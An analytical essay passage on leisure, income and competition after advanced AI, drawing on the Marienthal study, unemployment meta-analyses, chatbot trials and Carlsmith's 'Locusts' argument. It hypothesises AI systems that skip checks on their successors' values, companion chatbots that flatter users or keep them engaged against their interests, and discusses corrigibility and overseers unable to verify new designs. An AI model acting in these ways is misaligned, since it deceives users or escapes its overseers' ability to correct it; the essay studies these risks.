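#### Rules that people can change

Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. MacAskill takes up the idea and recommends that major new laws and institutions end on a set date unless people renew them. If people cannot agree on what to do, an expiring law lapses, whereas a law that can only be amended stays in force.

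He offers Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites, as a successful example. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Temporary terms can therefore make agreement easier, but Intelsat's members had other ways to communicate if the talks failed. People who depended on an expiring income guarantee for food would negotiate from a much weaker position.

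Calendar time might also be the wrong measure for when laws should expire. An upload running a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience 19 years in a week. MacAskill suggests that some laws could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. That would suit the uploads, but biological humans might then see their constitution lapse several times within a few weeks.

Jefferson's argument also depends on one generation replacing another. If nobody dies, the same people will be present at each renewal, and those who wrote the rules may be richer and more powerful than before. Letting rules expire creates an opportunity for moral progress, but it can't by itself improve people's views.

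Rules that people can change are the best protection against a permanent mistake, or a permanent tyrant if the tyrant can't control the vote, but the weakest protection for people whom voters no longer want to support. If each upload had a vote, a thousand uploads that doubled in number every week would have more than eight billion votes after 23 weeks, and could then abolish every guarantee that biological humans had. To prevent this, the rules would have to lock in who may vote and how copies count, and today's opinions on those questions are among the most likely to be wrong.

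## Evidence on free time, unearned income and absorbing technology

Keynes feared that people without work would have a collective breakdown, and Miller expected technology to draw them into pleasures that accomplished nothing. The closest evidence on both forecasts comes from people who have lost their jobs, won lotteries or spent their evenings with video games and chatbots. Each group differs in important ways from people in an automated future.

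### A village without work

The textile factory at Marienthal, a village about twenty miles south-east of Vienna, shut down in 1929, and most of the village lost its wages. Two years later a team of psychologists went to find out what had happened to the villagers. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal*, first published in 1933, describe 367 unemployed households containing 82% of the population. The team visited homes, collected life histories and asked villagers to write down what they did each hour. They hid behind a window and timed people walking down the main street.

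The villagers did not use their free time to read more. Loans from the Workers' Library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging for them and had just acquired another library's books. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper had fallen by 60% by 1930, although the unemployed could get it cheaply. Hundreds of villagers also had time to weed the village park, which people had once been proud of, but it became overgrown.

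The men found it hard to say where the time went, and most had stopped wearing a watch. One accounted for part of his morning with the words "In the meantime midday comes around." Of 100 men whose days the team classified, 35 were idle in the morning and 41 in the afternoon, not counting those playing cards at the Workmen's Club.

The women still had homes to run, and Jahoda and colleagues call them unpaid rather than unemployed. Of 68 men walking along the main street, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women. Many of the women still wanted to go back to the factory, even those who used to do housework half the night after a shift. They said this was not only for the money, as they also missed having company.

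The Marienthal team judged that only 7% of families had broken down, in despair or in apathy, although Marienthal has a reputation as a portrait of collapse. They called 23% "unbroken" and the other 70% "resigned". Resigned families had given up planning and hoping, but they kept the house in order, looked after their children and were sometimes quite cheerful. About sixty people, mostly young and probably among the most energetic, had emigrated, which may have made the village look more resigned.

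This partly supports Keynes's worry, since people with endless free time did less than they had when they were busy. But they were also very poor. Incomes had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages, and most of the families who kept a record of their meals ate meat once a week or not at all. Attitudes followed income. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, resigned families 30, despairing families 25 and apathetic families 19. Despair or apathy might also have made it harder for a household to bring in money, so the figures don't prove that poverty caused the despair, but it very likely contributed.

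The rules of unemployment relief also discouraged people from doing anything useful. Anyone who took casual work while drawing relief could lose the money for a long time, and neighbours sent the authorities 28 anonymous denunciations of people for such work in 1930 and 1931. A man who mended a farmer's fence risked his family's food. A rich automated society would have no reason to punish people for work like this.

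There were some signs of recovery too. The Theatre Club put on four productions in 1929, when people were afraid of starving, and ten in 1930. The wrestling club disbanded but later restarted. However, the Theatre Club's manager complained that the actors had lost their enthusiasm, and Jahoda and colleagues expected morale to get worse as clothes wore out and relief payments shrank.

The historian Charles Clavey (2019) places the study in Austrian Marxist debates about the condition and prospects of the working class. That background may help explain why the team paid so much attention to party membership and serious newspapers. It doesn't make their counts wrong, but someone with other ideals might have thought that growing tulips and telling tall stories at the club were respectable uses of free time.

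### What jobs supply besides pay

Marie Jahoda later developed a theory of why losing a job does so much harm. She called income the "manifest" function of employment, because it is the reason people give for working. Jobs also have five "latent" functions, which nobody designed them to have:

- *Time structure*: a job divides up the day and the week.
- *Social contact*: it brings people together with others outside the family.
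- *Collective purpose*: it makes them part of something larger than their own lives, and useful to others.
- *Status*: it earns them a recognised place in society.
- *Activity*: it makes them do things when they might otherwise do nothing.

Jahoda thought people need all five to stay mentally healthy. Hobbies and voluntary work could supply some of them, but usually not enough to replace a job. If she was right, a generous income alone would not protect people from the harm of having no work.

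In *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023), Paul, Scholl and colleagues tested the theory by combining 106 earlier studies, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. They measured the gap between employed and unemployed people in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different questionnaires. They also calculated how strongly each function predicted mental health when the others stayed the same.

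| What a job supplies | Advantage of employed over unemployed people | Independent link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Income | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Unemployed people lacked everything on Jahoda's list, and each item was correlated with mental health. Money had the strongest correlation, while merely being active had hardly any. Together the six items explained 19% of the variation in mental health between people. These are correlations, and poor mental health probably causes some of the deprivation, since a depressed person may stop seeing friends and come to feel useless to others.

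People who choose to be outside the labour market are a useful comparison because they have no job and are not looking for one. Students had nearly as much of the five latent functions as employed people, and homemakers did not differ significantly from employed people. Paul and colleagues suggest that this is because both groups still have close ties to employment. Students are preparing for jobs, and many parents at home are on leave from one. A simpler explanation is that students have to attend lectures at set times and parents have to feed their babies, even though neither is paid to. Under either explanation, the finding is only mildly encouraging about a world in which no one prepares for a career and, as Bostrom imagines, a machine could feed a baby better than a parent could.

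Retired people are closer to that world. They lacked the latent functions about as much as the unemployed did, and had much less social contact and activity than people in work. But they had lost very little status and were much better off financially than the unemployed. Paul and colleagues compared people's access to these things, not their happiness. If retired people were as contented as workers of a similar age and health, that would be strong evidence against Jahoda's claim that everyone needs the latent functions.

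There is good evidence that unemployment itself damages mental health. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined 237 cross-sectional and 87 longitudinal studies. Unemployed people were half a standard deviation more distressed than employed people, which would put the average employed person in better mental health than about 70% of the unemployed. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of those in work. Paul and Moser concluded from the longitudinal studies and natural experiments that unemployment causes distress, although distressed people are also slightly more likely to lose jobs and slower to find them.

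By the same figures, about two-thirds of unemployed people had no such problems. The harm was greater in poorer and more unequal countries and in those with weak protection for the unemployed, so it isn't a fixed human response to free time. It was also greater for men and for manual workers, perhaps because their identity depended more on their jobs or because they had less money to fall back on.

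Much of the harm may come from being out of work while others have jobs. Status shows the largest gap in the table, and an unemployed man could hardly lose status for lacking a job if nobody had one. The Marienthal study partly supports this. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that despair would set in at a higher income where only some people had lost their jobs, because people compare themselves with those around them. But most of Marienthal was out of work, and the men still drifted through the day, so comparison with employed neighbours can't be the whole explanation.

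Ninety years later, the employment service ran an experiment in the same place. From October 2020 it guaranteed a job to everyone in the municipality that includes Marienthal who had been unemployed for a year or nearly a year. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly assigned 62 participants to two groups, one of which started four months after the other, and compared them before the second group began work. The first group improved on income, security and all five of Jahoda's latent functions. Physical health and traits such as patience and trust, which the researchers had not expected to change so soon, changed little or not at all. The benefits largely lasted in later years.

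Most participants worked for a social enterprise on projects for the municipality, in jobs that the organisers had shaped around what each person could do. A job can therefore give people purpose and recognition even if a government created it partly for their benefit. This gives some support to Bostrom's defenders of artificial purpose, although the projects were useful to the town, and participants might have felt differently about pointless work. People still waiting to start already reported higher well-being and status than similar people in other towns. Having something to look forward to, which the resigned families of the 1930s lacked, seems to have helped.

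The new experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the work and how much from the wages, because participants got both. An earlier experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), which Kasy and Lehner mention, separates the two. Some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh got paid work, others got the same amount of cash without working, and a third group got neither. The work improved their psychological well-being substantially more than the cash alone. This is the most direct evidence for Jahoda's view that work provides something beyond money. But a refugee camp offers very little else to do, so the result shows the value of a job compared with near-total idleness. People in a rich society would also have sports clubs, choirs and cheap travel.

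### Money without losing a job

Unemployment takes away both work and income, whereas a lottery win adds income and leaves the winner free to keep working. Lotteries also choose winners at random among people who bought similar tickets, so winners and losers should, on average, have been equally willing to work before the draw.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied Swedish lottery players in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*. Winners earned modestly less from then on. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimated that each extra krona of unearned income reduces lifetime earnings by 0.17 kronor for someone aged 20 and by 0.04 for someone aged 60. A 20-year-old who won a million kronor would therefore earn about 170,000 less over the rest of her life, taking less than a fifth of her prize as time off and spending or saving the rest.

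The response began immediately and was similar for men and women and across levels of schooling. *The Effect of Wealth on Household Labor Supply*, a preliminary 2013 draft by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, used records of about 2.5 million players. In that version, the effect lasted more than ten years, some winners cut their hours while others stopped working altogether, and there was no sign that larger prizes had a disproportionate effect.

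Most people who receive a windfall keep working. They may like their jobs, value the company and status that come with them, or want more money. The lottery results don't distinguish between these motives, so we can't infer from them how winners would feel if nobody needed their work.

Weijers's remark that lottery winners soon feel about as happy as before also needs qualifying. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. These results are more encouraging for a desire theorist than for a hedonist, because satisfaction is partly a judgement about whether life is going as one wants. The survey found no evidence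 that unearned money makes people's lives worse.

Guaranteed income comes closer to what an automated society might pay everyone. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, ran a trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. The group receiving $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the other group and spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else. They felt less stressed in the first year, but not by the second.

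These results support neither the prediction that free money would lead to much more painting and study nor the prediction that it would lead to widespread idleness. But the payments were too small and too brief to test either prediction properly. $12,000 a year would not have replaced most people's wages, and recipients who knew the money would stop in three years had good reason to keep their jobs.

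Lottery winners and people in income trials also live among people who work. Their friends are busy on weekdays, employers still want them, and their children go to schools built around future careers. Living among people who keep these routines going may help winners cope, but it may also leave some of them lonely or aimless. A society in which everybody stopped working at once could therefore do better or worse than these studies suggest. Most people in Marienthal did stop at once, but they were too poor for their experience to settle the question.

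John Calhoun's mouse experiment is much weaker evidence than any of this, although popular accounts often treat it as a warning about abundance. Calhoun kept mice in a closed pen with unlimited food and water, and the colony grew, stopped raising its young and died out. But the mice were also crowded, and crowding may have caused the collapse. They couldn't leave, build another pen or agree on rules for sharing the one they had, whereas lottery winners can move house if they dislike their neighbours.

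### Games and artificial companions

Miller's forecast requires both free time and entertainment good enough to draw people away from work and family. Video games are an early test of whether entertainment can do that. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Mark Aguiar and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why American men in their twenties were working fewer hours, and why their hours had fallen more than those of older men. Time-use surveys showed that since 2004 these young men had shifted their leisure towards games and other recreational computing.

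Gaming might have risen only because the men couldn't find work and had more free time. To separate this from the attraction of better games, the economists estimated how much more young men normally play when they have more free time. They found that gaming is a "leisure luxury", meaning that it takes up a more than proportional share of any extra free time. But gaming had grown by more than the extra free time would predict, and they attributed the excess to improvements in the technology. They calculated that these improvements would reduce young men's working hours by 1.5% to 3%.

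For a man who works 40 hours a week, that is between 36 and 72 minutes. This is a noticeable effect from a product that costs little, but far from a general withdrawal into fantasy. The estimate also depends on a model that infers how much games improved from how much people played them, and it doesn't show whether the men were worse off. Research cited in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people intensely involved in online games had better psychological and social outcomes than lonely people who played more casually. Many online games are played with friends, and time spent that way isn't obviously wasted.

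Artificial companions could replace friends as well. So far, short studies have found benefits at least as often as harm. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and that the relief was greater than they had predicted. Loneliness also fell in a comparison group, which the paper attributes to asking people the same questions every day. But on most days the chatbot users were less lonely than the comparison group, so the chatbot probably caused part of the improvement. A week is too short to show whether users lose touch with friends and family.

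In the largest of these trials, Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

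By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but saw slightly less of other people. These changes are weak evidence about the effects of chatbots, because everyone in the trial used one, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could have been responsible. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and they show small differences. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. Participants' loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end far better than any of these conditions did.

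Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might talk to the chatbot more because he was lonely. Heavy use could also have made people lonelier, and both could be true at once, as Fang and colleagues say of loneliness and problematic internet use. Nobody can tell from these data how much each effect contributes to the link.

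*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play games. After three weeks, the chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. As predicted, people with a stronger wish for connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human tended to feel more effect on their relationships. The overall result may therefore hide some people who gain and others who withdraw.

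All these trials involve light use by people with other things to do. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. About half had full-time jobs, and most had never used a companion chatbot before. They talked to GPT-4o, which is well behind the systems available in late 2026. Ten years with a companion that remembers everything and is wittier than one's friends might have very different effects, good or bad, from four weeks of assigned chats averaging about five minutes a day.

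### Drift through engagement

The experience machine surveys provide some evidence about whether people would choose an artificial life if asked. People are more likely to end up in such a life without ever making that choice. A company that earns more when people use its product for longer can keep whichever changes lengthen their sessions, and its customers may come to live in a way they would never have agreed to.

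Suppose a company tests two versions of its companion app. When a user says goodnight, one version says goodnight back, and the other says it has been meaning to ask her something interesting. If the second version keeps people talking longer, the company adopts it and tests another change. Users can lose sleep as a result even if nobody at the company wants them to. An automated system that adjusts the app to increase minutes of use would find the same trick without anyone thinking of it, along with others that no designer would be willing to propose.

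The trial by Fang and colleagues gives an idea of how large one such step might be. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day and to the neutral one for 5.56, a difference of 11%. If a company found ten successive improvements of that size, daily use would nearly triple, without any single change big enough to make the user stop and think. Real improvements would probably become harder to find, but a system that learns about each user separately might find larger ones.

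Using an AI companion could change a person's tastes. A woman who talks to an endlessly patient companion every evening may begin to find her friends tiring, since they interrupt and have problems of their own. She then sees less of them, which makes the companion more attractive still. Each evening she does what she most wants to do, but she might have deleted the app at the beginning if she had seen where it would lead.

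An engaging product isn't necessarily harmful. People stay up late reading good novels and are glad they did. In the same trial, people who used the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, once the researchers had allowed for time spent, although the advantages of voice faded among heavier users. The harm depends on whether people value what holds their attention. Time spent can't show this, because someone may keep talking to a chatbot either because she loves the conversation or because she struggles to stop.

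The obvious remedy is to ask users the next morning whether they were glad to have spent the evening that way, and to train the system on their answers. This would remove some of the incentive to keep users up late, but the companion could still influence what they say. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots tend to echo users' beliefs, even false ones. A companion that agreed with everything a user said could easily leave her feeling that the evening had been well spent. It would be more informative to ask people after a month without the app, and to compare them with others who had kept using it.

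Work currently limits how far people drift into absorbing technology. Someone who has to catch a train at seven has a reason to put the phone down at midnight, and her colleagues may notice if she doesn't. The time structure Jahoda described therefore protects against absorbing technology as well as being a benefit in itself, and people without jobs would need to get it from somewhere else. A choir rehearsal or a child's breakfast would provide it, as long as the people involved still preferred each other's company to the technology.

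## Where the spending-later argument may fail

In Shulman's plan, the Eudaimonians race as hard as the Locusts and produce welfare only afterwards. They must therefore still want welfare when the race ends. A society could lose that desire while it waited to enjoy its wealth, just as someone who ends up spending every evening with a chatbot may never have decided to give up her friends. The Eudaimonians must also be willing and able to copy whatever their rivals do, and must keep what they win after the race. Carlsmith, in a talk from July 2025, gives reasons to doubt that they would meet any of these conditions.

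Carlsmith begins by separating two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats as one. The first is the multipolar trap, such as an arms race, which leaves everyone worse off and so gives everyone a reason to agree to stop. He is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier to reach. The second, harder problem is a rival whose values give it an inherent advantage, because it may be happy with the way things are going and so have no reason to stop competing.

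### Why Locusts won't bargain

Suppose two civilisations are racing for 100 empty galaxies. If both race at full speed, each burns 10 galaxies for fuel and ends up with 40. If both agree to go more slowly, they burn none and get 50 each. A utilitarian and a machine that wants paperclips would both accept, because each would have ten more galaxies to fill with happiness or paperclips. A Locust would refuse, and Carlsmith compares cooperating with such an agent to cooperating with a leopard. The Locust would consume 50 galaxies either way, and it wants to consume them as fast as possible, so the agreement would only make it wait.

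Whether the utilitarian can bargain with its rival, the Locust, depends on how impatient the Locust is. If the Locust cared only about how much it consumed in total, the utilitarian could offer it 51 galaxies to go slowly, and both would do better than if they raced. A bargain is impossible only if the Locust values speed so highly that nothing it could be given later would make up for going slowly.

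Carlsmith adds that Locusts might love building weapons, in which case no treaty could end an arms race with them. Threats might still deter them, because a Locust that cares about its future growth has a reason to avoid a war that would destroy half its factories, even if it loves building weapons.

Carlsmith's worry also depends on the Locusts gaining some advantage from burning galaxies. He imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If Sandberg is right that dust limits how fast a probe can travel, extra fuel would stop helping at some point. A way round that limit, perhaps sending other probes ahead to clear the dust, would give Shulman's supporters reason to doubt his argument, while firm evidence that no such way exists should reassure Carlsmith.

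### How decent values could be a handicap

Carlsmith lists several other ways people with good values could be at a disadvantage, even if every AI system pursued exactly the goals its owner intended.

An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal can't copy every strategy of a rival that is willing to. Suppose two companies want the same contract to build solar collectors, and one of them hides a failed safety test. The honest company can match its rival's factories and engineers, but it won't hide a failed test of its own. Honesty also attracts partners, so the honest company may lose little business if customers can check the facts. If they can't, it may be at a disadvantage on every contract, and its market share could shrink over time.

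A competitive method may also be terrible in itself. Bostrom granted that the most productive upload might be an anxious one who never rests, and a Locust would be willing to run billions of copies of her. If the Eudaimonians did the same to keep up, they would create misery on a huge scale throughout the race. A utilitarian could accept this if the eventual happiness were much greater. Someone who thinks it wrong to torment one person for another's benefit would have to refuse, and might therefore lose the race.

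Biological humans are another weak point, because they need air, warmth and food, and a rival made of software needs none of these. Guarding ten billion people takes a roughly fixed amount of resources, which would be a tiny share of what a civilisation with a galaxy has. But a rival could threaten to poison the Earth's atmosphere unless it got half the stars, and a machine that wants only paperclips would be harder to threaten in this way.

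It may be easier to persuade people of some values than others. If two equally clever AI systems were campaigning for votes, "your family deserves a bigger share" would probably win more support than "save everything for people who will live in a billion years". Carlsmith offers no evidence about which values have this advantage, and good values could have it, since many people find kindness appealing.

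Reflection takes time, so an agent that never asks whether its plan will hurt anyone can start sooner. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk considers the race to launch space probes an important example. A group that stopped to debate could lose nearly every galaxy to one that launched immediately, and the hasty group would still own those galaxies even if it later regretted what it did with them.

Critics can always make the strategy-stealing assumption look false by choosing the right rival, which Carlsmith admits is "a little cheat-sy". He chose Locusts because they want to do exactly what everyone else would agree not to do. It would be astonishing if no possible set of values had an advantage over one's own. Bad values can also be a handicap. A conqueror who wants billions of people to worship him, for instance, has to keep them alive. The competitors that actually arise will be a small sample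 of the possible ones and might include no Locusts, which Carlsmith considers a reason for hope. But he also thinks that competition pushes ordinary agents towards valuing power for its own sake, which, if true, weakens that reason.

Simulated markets could test part of this by having AI agents that never lie compete with equally capable agents that do. If the honest agents did as well as the others, even where lies were hard to detect, there would be less reason to worry that moral constraints are a competitive disadvantage. If the honest agents steadily fell behind, Christiano's assumption would need a large exception.

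### Successors who may not share the plan

Carlsmith also mentions agents who don't much mind what their descendants value, and so save the resources they would need to control those values. This could matter more than anything else on his list, because the case for spending later assumes that an agent can use few resources to ensure that its successors share its values.

Suppose two AI systems each design their own replacement every year. One tries to make its replacement care about human happiness, and spends time checking that it does. The other tries only to make its replacement powerful, so it skips the check and starts on the next design. It can also use promising designs that nobody yet understands well enough to check.

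A careful system has to check every new design. If this reduces its annual growth from 10% to 9.9%, and it starts out as wealthy as a less careful rival, its share of their combined wealth falls to 45% after 200 years, 29% after 1,000 and about 1% after 5,000. But growth can't continue at that rate for thousands of years, and there will be little left to redesign once designs approach the limits of technology. If they get there in two centuries, the careful system loses only about a tenth of its original share.

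People already face similar choices. Some give to charity while they are young because they expect to become less generous, and some religious believers avoid books that might weaken their faith. Both give up some money or knowledge to protect their values. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, but a country that sent out no settlers to avoid this might have had less influence in the end. Britain lost its American colonies, yet most Americans speak English and their courts still draw on English common law.

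An agent can also be too careless, because if its descendants share none of its values, their success does nothing to spread those values. Competition should therefore favour an intermediate amount of care. That amount is probably lowest at a frontier, where fast expansion brings large gains and new designs are hardest to check. In a full region, the average lineage can only replace itself, so there is less to gain from haste.

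Engineers might make checking easier by building minds in modules, so that they could replace the parts that predict and plan without touching the part that contains the goal. Current AI systems don't divide so neatly, and a component labelled "goal" might not be what drives a system's behaviour. Even a perfectly preserved goal can stop meaning what its designers intended. Suppose an old system recognised happy people by a pattern in its model of the world. If its replacement models the world differently, that pattern might match nothing, or match photographs of people smiling.

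Ordinary error correction has a similar weakness. Shulman's probes can compare copies of their instructions and repair a damaged one, but a redesigned mind is supposed to differ from its predecessor, and comparing the two won't reveal which differences matter. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes a more promising idea of Christiano's about "corrigible" agents, roughly, ones that help their overseers correct them. An agent that pursues a slightly distorted version of its overseer's values will tend to pass on the distortion, and later generations may add more. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's actual values, even if its own version of them is wrong, which should keep mistakes from building up over generations.

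This works only if the overseer is alive, or has left a very good record of what she valued, and understands the designs she approves. If new designs appear every week and she needs a month to consider each one, the careful system falls behind. AI systems could help her check more quickly, but she would need some way to know she could trust them.

A machine that insists on paperclips for ever has to check its successors' values as carefully as one that insists on human happiness. Neither has an advantage over the other, but both could lose to agents that accept almost any powerful descendant. It is hard to say how bad that would be, because the descendants might resemble an alien species, with mixed and changing values, and some of them might live well. If people can't keep control of their successors' values, they may do better to build minds whose own flourishing would be good than servants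 that have to stay loyal for a billion years.

Much depends on whether verifying a new system's goals becomes easier or harder, relative to designing it, as minds become more capable. If researchers found that verification took a shrinking share of the design effort, people who find the successor argument persuasive should mostly stop worrying. If that share grew with each generation, or if the most capable designs were usually the ones nobody could verify, believers in spending later should become much less confident.

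### Whether defenders could hold what they reach

Even if the Eudaimonians kept their values and claimed a good share of the universe, they would still have to defend it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that space is defence-dominant in most respects, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can easily protect them. On that basis, the commenter estimates that leaving Locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value.

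That seems too low unless the Locusts start with very little. Defence protects what the Eudaimonians hold, but not the galaxies that the Locusts reach first. If the Locusts took half of everything where defence was easy and all of it where defence was hard, the expected loss would be 60% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%).

The commenter expects defence to have the advantage because things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. In a 2026 video, Wiblin goes through a more detailed analysis by Millidge, who imagines a war between two civilisations that each control the energy of a whole galaxy. The attackers live in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, and can use lasers, fast projectiles or invasion fleets.

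Lasers would give no warning. If the attackers could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet like the Earth, they would blow it apart within a few thousandths of a second. But they would have to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict a star's position by then, but not that of a habitat that kept changing course at random.

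Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light. One launched at 90% of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders could make it miss without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly sideways. An invasion fleet would have to slow down as it arrived, which would make it visible for thousands of years. It would then have to fight a whole galaxy with only what it had brought.

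An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, disputes much of the physics but accepts that the conclusion is probably right. Its best point is that laser beams spread. Infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, sent from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, would cover a patch nearly 60 million kilometres across when it reached our galaxy. To focus the beam on a planet, the attackers would need a mirror, or a coordinated array of mirrors, several million kilometres across. That is much smaller than the Earth's orbit, so a civilisation that could surround stars with machinery might be able to build one.

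Another of the critique's objections is that deflecting a projectile takes a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules for one of a million tonnes. But accelerating the same projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much, so this figure supports the case for defence. The critique's objection that the analysis assumes two equally powerful civilisations is stronger, because an attacker with vastly more energy could send more projectiles than the defenders could deflect.

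Making a civilisation hard to hit could also make it less efficient. Wiblin recommends that defenders take the hydrogen out of their stars and share it among billions of habitats on random courses. The argument for defence in the comments on Carlsmith's talk includes a warning that the most efficient structures in space may be huge ones that can't dodge. If dispersing halved the use a civilisation got out of its galaxy, it would lose half the galaxy's value to the threat of attack, even if nobody ever fired. Signals would also take longer to pass between scattered computers, which would be a serious loss for a single enormous mind but not for people who live in small towns.

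If conquering a well-defended galaxy takes more resources than it yields, even Locusts have little reason to attack it, because they would grow faster by leaving it alone. Wiblin's main exception is an attacker that values the other side's destruction for its own sake. He expects most galaxies to stay with whoever settles them first. If so, later wars are less of a worry, but the initial race matters more, and a civilisation that stops to reflect stands to lose more.

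Defenders also have less of an advantage over short distances. Within a single galaxy, attackers would aim using information years or centuries old instead of millions of years old, and on Earth a missile can arrive in minutes. Wiblin points out that humanity is extremely vulnerable while it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. Good values would have to survive this early period before the distances between galaxies could protect them.

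The case for optimism about defence would be weaker if engineers found that projectiles could stay hidden until it was too late to deflect them, or that dispersed habitats wasted most of a galaxy's energy. It would be stronger if they found that dispersed habitats were nearly as efficient as the giant structures.

### A weapon that nobody could stop

Dispersing across a galaxy would not protect against vacuum decay, if it is possible. Physicists call the lowest-energy state of a system its vacuum. *Destroying the universe* explains that a system can also be in a false vacuum, which is stable against small disturbances although a lower-energy state exists, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If our universe is in a false vacuum and something pushed one small region out of that state, a bubble of true vacuum would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light. It would change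 the effective laws of physics and destroy everything it reached.

A single colony might be able to trigger vacuum decay. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that in a large enough civilisation somebody almost certainly would. If a galaxy contained a million independent societies, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per century of triggering it, the chance that at least one did so would be 0.1% in the first century, 63% over 100,000 years and more than 99.99% over a million years. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering across the galaxy, and suggests that effective government may have to be in place before anyone settles other stars.

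That calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If AI monitors travelled with every group of settlers and the galaxy's total risk halved each century, the chance of disaster would be at most about 0.2%, however long the civilisation lasted. It is unclear whether anyone could supervise a galaxy so closely without tyranny.

JordanStone also expects destruction to beat defence in general at the limits of technology. He notes that countries took thousands of years to create, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. This is weak evidence about space, because cities can't move and missiles reach them quickly. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objects that most of the disasters he lists either allow some defence against them, as with self-replicating probes, or depend on shaky assumptions about physics.

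Vacuum decay is the hardest of these to dismiss, but it may be impossible. JordanStone puts the chance that it could happen at 50%. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who defends the 80% estimate puts the chance that agents in our universe could cause it at about 40%. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of physicists, but only 20 replied, 19% of those asked, so it is at best a rough guide to expert opinion.

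Most Locusts would have no use for vacuum decay, because it would leave them nothing to consume. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk describes a strange exception in which an agent that uses resources quickly might start the decay deep inside its own territory. The outer regions would survive for a while, and patient rivals might not bother to fight for them because they would soon be destroyed.

Even a small risk of destruction would be a reason not to wait too long. Locusts get what they want throughout the race, but the Eudaimonians leave most of their welfare until the end. If there were a 1% chance of destruction every million years, a civilisation would have practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. The Eudaimonians should then produce much of their welfare early, even if doing so slowed them down.

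As the universe expanded, distant groups of galaxies would move out of one another's reach. A civilisation that survived until then would be safe from vacuum decay that began in another group.

JordanStone expects progress on the standard model, the current theory of particles and forces, to eventually show whether vacuum decay is possible. If it isn't, the strongest reason to think that one reckless colony could ruin everything would disappear. If a single spacecraft could trigger it, even people confident about defence in space would have to accept that every colony needed close supervision.

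## Whether people would keep an income and protection once their labour is not needed

Someone whose employer replaces her with software still needs an income, and she needs whoever holds power to look after her or at least leave her alone. Most visions of leisure after advanced AI assume that she would have both.

### What an income for everyone would cost

As an illustration, paying $50,000 a year to each of 8.2 billion people would cost $410 trillion, more than three and a half times world output in 2024, which was a little over $110 trillion. If the economy grew to a hundred times that size and the population stayed the same, the payments would take about 4% of output, and that share would keep shrinking as the economy grew further.

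At 3% growth a year, the economy would take about 156 years to grow a hundredfold, and at 30% about 18 years. The payments would be harder to fund before then. When the economy was ten times its 2024 size, they would take 37% of output, about as much as many rich countries' governments now spend in total. People who lost their jobs earlier would have to manage on less.

Those who could afford the payments might not make them. Rich countries now give about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. If a few countries owned nearly all the AI companies, most of the 4% would have to go abroad, and their voters would have to become about ten times as generous.

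### When land and energy become too expensive

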